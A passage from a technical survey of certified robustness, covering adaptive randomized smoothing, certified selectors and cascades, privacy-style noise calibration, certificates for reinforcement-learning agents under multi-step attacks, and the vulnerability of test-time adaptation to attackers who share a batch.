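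The paper's headline gains of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 are relative to Jeong and Shin's method, and amount to about six percentage points each. Untuned fixed noise at σ = 0.5 still did better than the tuned dual system at every radius in the table except 2. The dual system does cover a wide range of radii with one classifier. It certifies some images at radius 2, where fixed noise at σ = 0.5 certifies none, and it is far more accurate on unaltered images than fixed noise at σ = 1.

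ImageNet results follow the same pattern, with a choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Jeong and Shin, tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing, tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

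Here too, σ = 0.5 was better at every radius up to 1.5. At radius 2, the dual system did worse than both the earlier adaptive method and fixed noise at σ = 1.

The selector was less accurate with more options. On CIFAR-10 without tuning, a choice between 0.25 and 0.5 gave 78.4% accuracy at radius 0 and 48.4% at radius 0.5, while four options from 0.25 to 1 gave 66.4% and 35.0%. Every extra option adds boundaries where the choice can change and more chances to choose badly.

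Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 votes per stage took 22.6 seconds, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Training can take much more computation. Sun's group ran 128 graphics cards for 42 hours to find the best noise level for each ImageNet training image. On CIFAR-10, they found that a fifth of the training images would have been enough for nearly the same results.

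### Choosing between whole models

The same reasoning applies when the system chooses a model instead of a noise level. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a large, accurate but uncertified network with a smaller, certifiable one, and a selector sends each image to one of them. An image gets a certificate only if the selector provably keeps sending it to the certifiable network and that network provably keeps its label. Without the proof about the selector, an attacker could divert the image to the uncertified network.

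Both proofs in that system are deterministic, so neither the network nor the selector needs random noise. On CIFAR-10, the system labelled 90.1% of unaltered images correctly and certified 27.5% against perturbations up to L∞ size 2/255. Images sent to the large network get no certificate. According to eth-sri's *ACE*, the published code for the method, certifying that network is usually neither feasible nor successful.

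*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) replaced the selector and the certifiable network with smoothed versions. Its certificate uses the smaller of the two radii and gives each vote half of the allowed failure probability, as Dual Randomized Smoothing later did. Its selector chooses whether to use smoothing at all, while the one in Dual Randomized Smoothing chooses how much noise to add to a classifier that is always smoothed.

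For each noisy copy, their selector measures the entropy of the certifiable network's output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and votes for that network if the entropy is below a threshold. The table shows results on 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5. The last column gives the share of images that the selector provably sends to the smoothed network under every perturbation within radius 1.

| Entropy threshold | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at radius 1 | Choice certified at radius 1 |
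|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (large network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1 (smoothed network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and certifies more than a quarter of the images. But more than half of the images are then correctly labelled only if nobody attacks them, or have certificates smaller than 1, so most of the ordinary accuracy comes from images without a useful certificate.

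Sun's group extended this kind of routing to several specialised models, each trained for a particular noise level. They point out that a smoothed router could also choose among models with deterministic certificates, because the theorem doesn't depend on the method used to prove R_c.

### Certifying the label while the choice changes

Proving that the choice is constant can be stricter than necessary, since two different choices may lead to the same label. Jeong and Shin's cascaded smoothing takes advantage of this. It starts with the highest noise level and accepts the winning label only if that label's probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no label passes at any level.

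Suppose that the threshold is one half and that the cascade stops at level σ_k with label A. An attacker can change the answer in two ways. One is to push A's probability at σ_k below one half. The other is to push a rival above one half at a noisier level, where the cascade would then stop too early. The certified radius is the smallest perturbation that could do either:

R = the smaller of σ_kΦ⁻¹(pA) and the lowest σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − p_j)

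Here σ_j ranges over the noisier levels, and p_j is the probability of the strongest label other than A at that level.

For example, suppose that σ = 1 gives A a probability of 40% and its strongest rival 30%, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.25, where A gets 99%. An attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.58 to remove A's majority at σ = 0.25, and at least 0.52 to give the rival a majority at σ = 1. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52. A perturbation of 0.25 might give A a majority at σ = 1, in which case the cascade would stop there and still return A. A certificate that also required the cascade to stop at the same level would therefore have a radius of only 0.25.

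One weakness of the cascade, as Sun's group point out, is that it stops at the noisiest level that gives an answer, even when a less noisy one would give a larger radius. If A has 55% of the votes at σ = 1 and 99% at σ = 0.25, the cascade certifies a radius of 0.13 instead of 0.58. Its running time also depends on how many levels an image needs. On CIFAR-10, an image took 14 seconds with one level, 28 with two and 42 with three.

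*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) also lets the choice change, but for text. The attacker may insert, delete or substitute a limited number of tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes). The defence randomly deletes tokens from many copies of the text and takes a majority vote on the label.

An example with a fixed deletion rate shows why this protects against insertions. Suppose that the system deletes each token with probability 0.9 and that label A wins 95% of the votes. If the attacker inserts k tokens, the system deletes all of them with probability 0.9^k, and what remains then has the same distribution as before the attack. A therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9^k, which is above one half for up to six insertions.

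Longer texts can often lose a larger share of their tokens and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. Inserting or deleting tokens therefore also changes the rate. Huang's group derived a lower bound on A's probability that allows for two different rates. The bound depends on the texts only through their lengths and the length of their longest common subsequence.

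The program can then check every case, because there are few ways to divide a fixed number of edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions. Five edits, for example, allow 21 combinations. There is no similar short list of cases to check for the noise levels that a neural network might assign to all the images near x.

Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts in a certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five additional edits, because each additional substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

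### An earlier lesson from private databases

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to fit noise to the data. The usual method adds enough noise to hide the largest effect that one record could have on the answer in any database. This can be far more noise than is necessary for a particular database. Using the local sensitivity, the largest effect that changing one record could have on the answer for the actual data, would reduce the noise.

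Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a 2007 conference paper, showed why this fails. Take two databases of five numbers between 0 and 100:

- 0, 0, 0, 0, 100
- 0, 0, 0, 100, 100

Both databases have a median of 0. Changing one number in the upper database cannot move its median, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the system adds no noise. In the lower database, changing a 0 to 100 moves the median to 100, so the system adds a lot of noise. Anyone who receives an answer other than 0 knows that it came from the lower database. The amount of noise therefore reveals the record that the noise was supposed to hide, much as an input-dependent σ can reveal a perturbation.

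Nissim and colleagues' repair is a smooth upper bound S on the local sensitivity. For any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record, it must satisfy

S(x) ≤ e^b · S(x′)

for a small constant b. The smallest such bound takes the local sensitivity of every possible database, multiplies it by e^(−b) for each record in which that database differs from the actual one, and uses the largest result. For 101 zeros, 50 numbers have to change before the median becomes sensitive to a single further change. With b = 0.1, the bound is therefore 100 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.67, instead of 100.

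The slowly varying noise of Súkeník and colleagues follows the same principle by limiting how much the logarithm of the noise level can change between nearby inputs. In both settings, the limit tightens as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Nissim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for Gaussian noise in which b shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d.

*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) proposed a repair that is closer to certifying the choice. The method, propose-test-release, starts with a proposed limit on the sensitivity and tests whether the data are far from every database that would violate it. If they are, the system releases the answer with noise suited to that limit. Otherwise it returns no answer.

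One of their algorithms estimates how spread out the data are. It divides the possible results into bins and counts how many records would have to change to move the result into another bin. This count changes by at most one when one record changes, so a little noise is enough to protect it. For 1,000 records, the noisy count must exceed about 49 before the algorithm answers. If the result lies close to the edge of a bin, the algorithm tries a second set of bins, shifted by half a bin's width.

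Like R_σ, the count measures the distance to the nearest input that would change the choice. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every database, so the system must refuse to answer when the count is small. But a robustness certificate applies to one image at a time, so the system can still classify an image when a small change to it would change the choice, and report a small radius.

Dwork and Lei also found that, with smooth bounds, a single extreme value can force the system to add enormous noise to the median, even when the local sensitivity is zero. Their own test avoids this but sometimes gives no answer.

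### When to certify the choice

Certifying the choice works best when the system has a few distinct options and most inputs lie far from the boundaries between them. Suppose that the classifier uses σ = 0.5 and gives label A 90% of the votes, for an ordinary radius of 0.64. If the system pays for a first look at σ₁ = 1 out of a leakage budget, the radius falls to 0.57 for every such image. With a certified selector at σ_e = 1, the result depends on how well its votes agree:

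| Selector votes for the winning option | R_σ | Final radius |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 72% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The certified selector is therefore better for images on which about 72% or more of its votes agree, provided both methods choose equally well. Below that, the leakage budget gives a larger radius because it allows the choice to change.

A leakage budget is also better when the setting can vary continuously, as with a mask that has a separate weight for every pixel. Even a tiny perturbation usually changes such a mask slightly, so R_σ would be zero. Rounding the weights would create regions where the mask is constant, but with thousands of pixels, at least one weight is likely to be close to a rounding boundary.

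The two methods can also be combined by using a certified selector to choose between several adaptive classifiers, each with its own leakage budget. As long as the selector's choice doesn't change, the chosen classifier's certificate applies, so the final radius is again the smaller of the selector's radius and the classifier's.

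## Attackers who act over several rounds

A program that plays a game or steers a robot receives a new observation at every step, and an attacker can watch how each step turns out before choosing the next perturbation. Gaussian noise still gives a guarantee against this attacker if the total size of the perturbations is limited, but the guarantee covers the result of the whole run instead of each decision. Guarantees are harder to obtain for a classifier that keeps adapting from one user's input to the next, because an attacker can change the answer to an input without perturbing that input.

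### Why the one-shot proof fails

An agent is a program that receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward at each step. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Suppose the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before applying its policy. The theorem of Cohen's group does not directly apply here, even if we join all the observations of an episode, such as one game, into a single long input.

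That theorem compares two noise distributions of the same shape whose centres differ by a fixed δ. In an episode, δ is not fixed, because the agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in the first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the second perturbation.

In an episode with two observations, each a single number, suppose the attacker leaves the first one alone, then raises the second by 1 if the first noise value was positive and lowers it by 1 otherwise. The pairs of noisy observations would form a round cloud without the attack, but the attack moves the right half of the cloud up and the left half down. No single shift of the whole cloud can do this, so the one-shot proof does not apply.

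### Moving the whole budget to the first step

Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee for this setting and called the method Policy Smoothing. Their attacker has a total L2 budget of B for the whole episode. Let p be the probability of some result, such as a win, when nobody attacks. Under any such attack, the probability of that result is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the single-image bound with B in place of ‖δ‖. If an agent with σ = 1 wins 95% of its games without an attacker, it wins at least 74% against an attacker with B = 1, however many steps a game takes.

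The proof first removes the attacker's randomness. Some sequence of coin flips does at least as much harm as the average, so an attacker who flips coins may as well use that sequence every time. Each perturbation is then a fixed function of the history. Leaving part of the budget unused in the episode doesn't help the attacker, so the proof assumes that the attacker uses all of it.

The next step is the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, which is proved by working backwards from the end of the episode. Given everything before the last noise draw, the last perturbation is a fixed shift. With Gaussian noise, the worst-case probability depends only on the shift's length, so the attacker can always point the last shift in the same direction without weakening the attack. The length of that shift depends only on the remaining budget.

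Given the history before them, the last two perturbations also form a fixed shift. The attacker again does at least as well by using all the remaining budget on the earlier of the two. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first step. This leaves an attacker who changes one number in the first observation by B and then does nothing, which the one-shot proof covers.

Attacking early may be a poor strategy in a real game such as Pong, but the lemma concerns the worst game consistent with p, in which the outcome depends only on the first observation. Kumar and colleagues construct such a game to show that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Their game lasts one step, and the agent earns the reward only if one number in its noisy observation falls below a threshold.

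### Total reward in Cartpole and Pong

Earlier methods certified that each action would stay the same. If the proof fails at even one step, these methods no longer give a practical bound on the total reward. Policy Smoothing allows actions to change, because an agent can make mistakes and still succeed. A Pong agent, for example, can make many wrong moves while the ball is far away and still win.

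The agent also takes no majority vote. It draws noise once per step and acts on the result, so it needs almost no extra computation to play. Its behaviour remains random, and the certificate gives a probability or an average over episodes, not a guarantee about any particular episode.

To calculate the certificate, the defender runs many episodes without an attacker. In a game that the agent either wins or loses, the defender uses the share of wins to calculate a lower limit on p. For other scores, the defender bounds the probability of exceeding each possible score and combines these bounds into a limit on the average. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps and earns a point for each step that the pole stays up. The average score is therefore the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each of the 200 steps.

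Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents on Cartpole and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, usually after about 100 steps, using 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. In both games, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average reward at larger attack budgets was higher than undefended agents' average under an actual attack. That attack reserved its budget for steps where a wrong action would do a lot of harm. A version adapted to the smoothed agents did far less damage than the bound allows, but the researchers could not tell whether the bound was too loose or the attack too weak.

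The Atari games in these tests randomly interfere with the agent's actions. Without this interference, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it immune to every perturbation.

The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 goals wins. The theorem has to allow for games in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, whereas each new round of Pong starts almost afresh. If an attacker perturbs every round by the same amount, the total budget grows with the square root of the number of rounds. At σ/2 per round, an outcome that has a 95% probability without an attack is guaranteed at least 87% over one round. Over 21 rounds, the total budget is 2.3σ and the guarantee falls to 26%. The agent cannot simply add more noise, because it still has to see the ball.

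A model can avoid this decline if each output depends only on the last w inputs. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) considers such models. Altering one input can affect at most w of their outputs, so the paper's certificate bounds the average loss of performance by the average perturbation size, and this bound does not weaken as the stream gets longer.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) bound the average reward directly in *ReCePS* by solving an optimization problem. They report higher certified averages than Policy Smoothing and also cover L1 limits and attackers who replace a limited number of actions. For L2 attacks, Kumar's bound is already the best that the reward distribution allows when the probabilities are exact, so the improvement must come from how the methods handle a finite number of episodes. Kumar's bound is the best possible because the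 reward might depend on a single number in the first observation, and one attack would then be the worst for every possible score.

An average can hide a few disastrous episodes. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a different measure of the total reward X:

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0

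For β close to zero, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so unpredictable rewards lower the result. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified values, especially against large budgets, but too much caution in training lowered the values again.

### The same bound from adding up leakage

Privacy accounting gives a shorter proof of the Policy Smoothing bound. At step t, the policy receives a Gaussian measurement with leakage ‖δₜ‖/σ. The action, the game's response and the reward follow the same rules with or without an attack, so they are post-processing and add no leakage. The squared leakages sum to at most B²/σ², so the total leakage is at most μ = B/σ. Treating "the agent wins" as the observer's test shows that the agent wins under attack with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ), as before.

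The attacker chooses how large a perturbation to make at each step as the episode unfolds. Regehr and colleagues call a sequence "partially adaptive" if its leakages are fixed in advance, and the composition rule for such sequences does not cover this attacker. The argument requires Smith and Thakurta's stronger theorem, which lets each leakage depend on earlier outputs. A game has no privacy filter to stop the attacker at the limit B, so we have to assume that the attacker stays within it.

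Both proofs depend on Gaussian noise. The proof by Kumar's group requires that the direction of a shift not matter, and Tran and colleagues showed that the corresponding filter can fail for non-Gaussian mechanisms.

### A limit on every possible path

In September 2026, Khilji and colleagues extended this accounting to systems that check an action before carrying it out. At each step, a controller uses the history to choose a target action. The program draws several noisy proposals around the target, a verifier checks them in order, and the program carries out the first that passes. If none passes, it tries a fixed list of fallback actions, and stops if those fail too.

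The attacker shifts the target by Δₜ before the program draws the noise. The shift may depend on the whole history and on the attacker's private random numbers. Several proposals give several looks at the shifted target, so they leak more than one. For N proposals whose noise has correlation ρ, the squared leakage is

κ‖Δₜ‖²/σ², where κ = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Four independent proposals have κ = 4. With a correlation of about 0.94, as in the group's experiments, κ is only 1.05.

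The theorem requires these squared leakages to add up to at most μ² on every path the episode could take. A limit on the average total would be too weak, because an attacker could leave most episodes alone and overwhelm a few, making a nearly certain result fail more often than the bound permits.

Some paths may use less than the limit, so the proof adds an imaginary final measurement that brings every path's total to exactly μ². The logarithm of the ratio between the attacked and unattacked densities is then M − μ²/2. Without an attack, M is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance μ², however the attacker divides the budget. The comparison is therefore the same as for a single shift, and a result that has probability p without an attack has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ) under attack.

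This guarantee covers shifts in the target action. To cover altered camera images, the defender would also need a proven limit on how much the controller magnifies the alterations. The guarantee fails if the attacker can change the verifier, the fallback actions or the environment's behaviour in some other way.

Khilji's group tested the method on SafetyPointGoal2, a simulated navigation task, with three trained controllers and 256 starting configurations. A run succeeded if it incurred no safety cost before reaching its first goal or completing 500 steps. Without an attack, between 187 and 211 runs succeeded, depending on the controller and the number of proposals. The method guaranteed success rates of 56% to 66% for a total shift of up to 0.02.

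That budget covers the whole run and is small, about a tenth of the noise level in a single step. Most of the gap between the observed and guaranteed rates comes from the limited number of runs, which supported lower limits of only 60% to 69% even without a shift. Most successful runs also ended when time ran out, so the certificate does not show that the controllers can complete the task.

### When one user's input changes another's answer

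A smoothed agent can remember its noisy observations from earlier steps, or even retrain on them, without invalidating its certificate, because the budget B covers every perturbation in the episode. A certificate for a single input does not cover perturbations to earlier inputs.

Many test-time adaptation systems keep their new settings after each batch. If θₜ is the current setting and Xₜ the next batch, the system computes

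θₜ₊₁ = A(θₜ, Xₜ)

and uses θₜ₊₁ to classify the batch. In a shared service, Xₜ may contain inputs from several users, all of which affect the settings. A certified radius for one user's input x limits changes to x and assumes that the other inputs stay the same. An attacker who submits some of those other inputs can leave x unchanged. Measured by the change to x, the attack has size zero, so it lies within every certified radius.

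*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates a selective attack of this kind. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation rule or the other users' inputs, and can submit only their own images. They try to make the system give a chosen label to images with a certain marker, such as a sticker on a photographed object, while treating other images much as usual.

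They tested five adaptation methods and two kinds of marker on sets of artificially degraded photographs. The table shows how often marked images received the attacker's label.

| Test set | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | about 3% | 79% to 96% |
| CIFAR-100-C | under 1% | 67% to 93% |
| ImageNet-C | about 0% | 88% to 97% |

The attack works only if the attacker's images and the marked images are in the same batch. Filters that discard images with uncertain predictions did not stop it, because the model was more confident about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones. Averaging the model's weights over time reduced the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it to about 41%.

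Damage can also spread between devices. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied devices that adapt to their own inputs and send the resulting updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. An attacker who altered the inputs on one compromised device made the models on other devices less accurate, without ever seeing those devices' data.

A smoothed classifier with fixed settings avoids this problem because its answer to one user doesn't depend on what others submit. Resetting the model after every batch, as dent does, protects later batches but not users who share a batch with the attacker.

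### Counting the whole stream as the input

If a system keeps its settings between batches, its predictions depend on every input since the last reset, including the order of those inputs and how they were batched, as well as on the input being classified. A certificate has to specify how many of these inputs the attacker may control, what those inputs may contain, and how far the attacker may alter other users' inputs. The same applies to systems that store earlier answers, since their answers also depend on past queries.

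*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate for models that learn from a stream of data. At each step, the model updates its settings θ using one data point. With a fixed probability q, that point comes from an attacker who has seen everything so far and may choose any point from an allowed set. Otherwise, it comes from the normal data distribution.

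Let ℓ(θ) be the harm done by settings θ, and let θ′ be the settings after the next update. For any function λ of the settings, the long-run average harm is at most the largest possible value of

E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

over all settings θ and all points that the attacker may choose. The function λ works like an account balance. If this expression never exceeds C, the expected harm at each step is at most C plus the expected fall in the balance. Over a long run, these changes in the balance cancel out, which leaves an average of at most C.

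Suppose a system estimates an average by moving its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new number. Normal data average 0, and the attacker supplies 5% of the data and can submit numbers up to 10. Let the harm be the estimate, ℓ(θ) = θ, and let λ(θ) = θ/η. The θ terms cancel when we add the harm to the expected change in λ, which leaves the expected value of the next number. That is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the attacker cannot push the long-run average of the estimate above 0.5, whatever they observe and however they time their submissions.

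Bose and colleagues derived usable bounds only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, both far simpler than the networks used in test-time adaptation. Their certificate limits average harm over time but does not guarantee any individual answer. It also assumes that the attacker cannot raise their share of the data. A shared service would have to enforce this by limiting how much each user can submit.

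A defender could instead add noise to every update and count the attacker's past inputs as altered training examples, as certificates against backdoor attacks do. The leakage would then grow with the number of inputs the attacker submitted. To keep it within a fixed limit, the system would eventually have to stop adapting or return to settings the attacker hadn't influenced.
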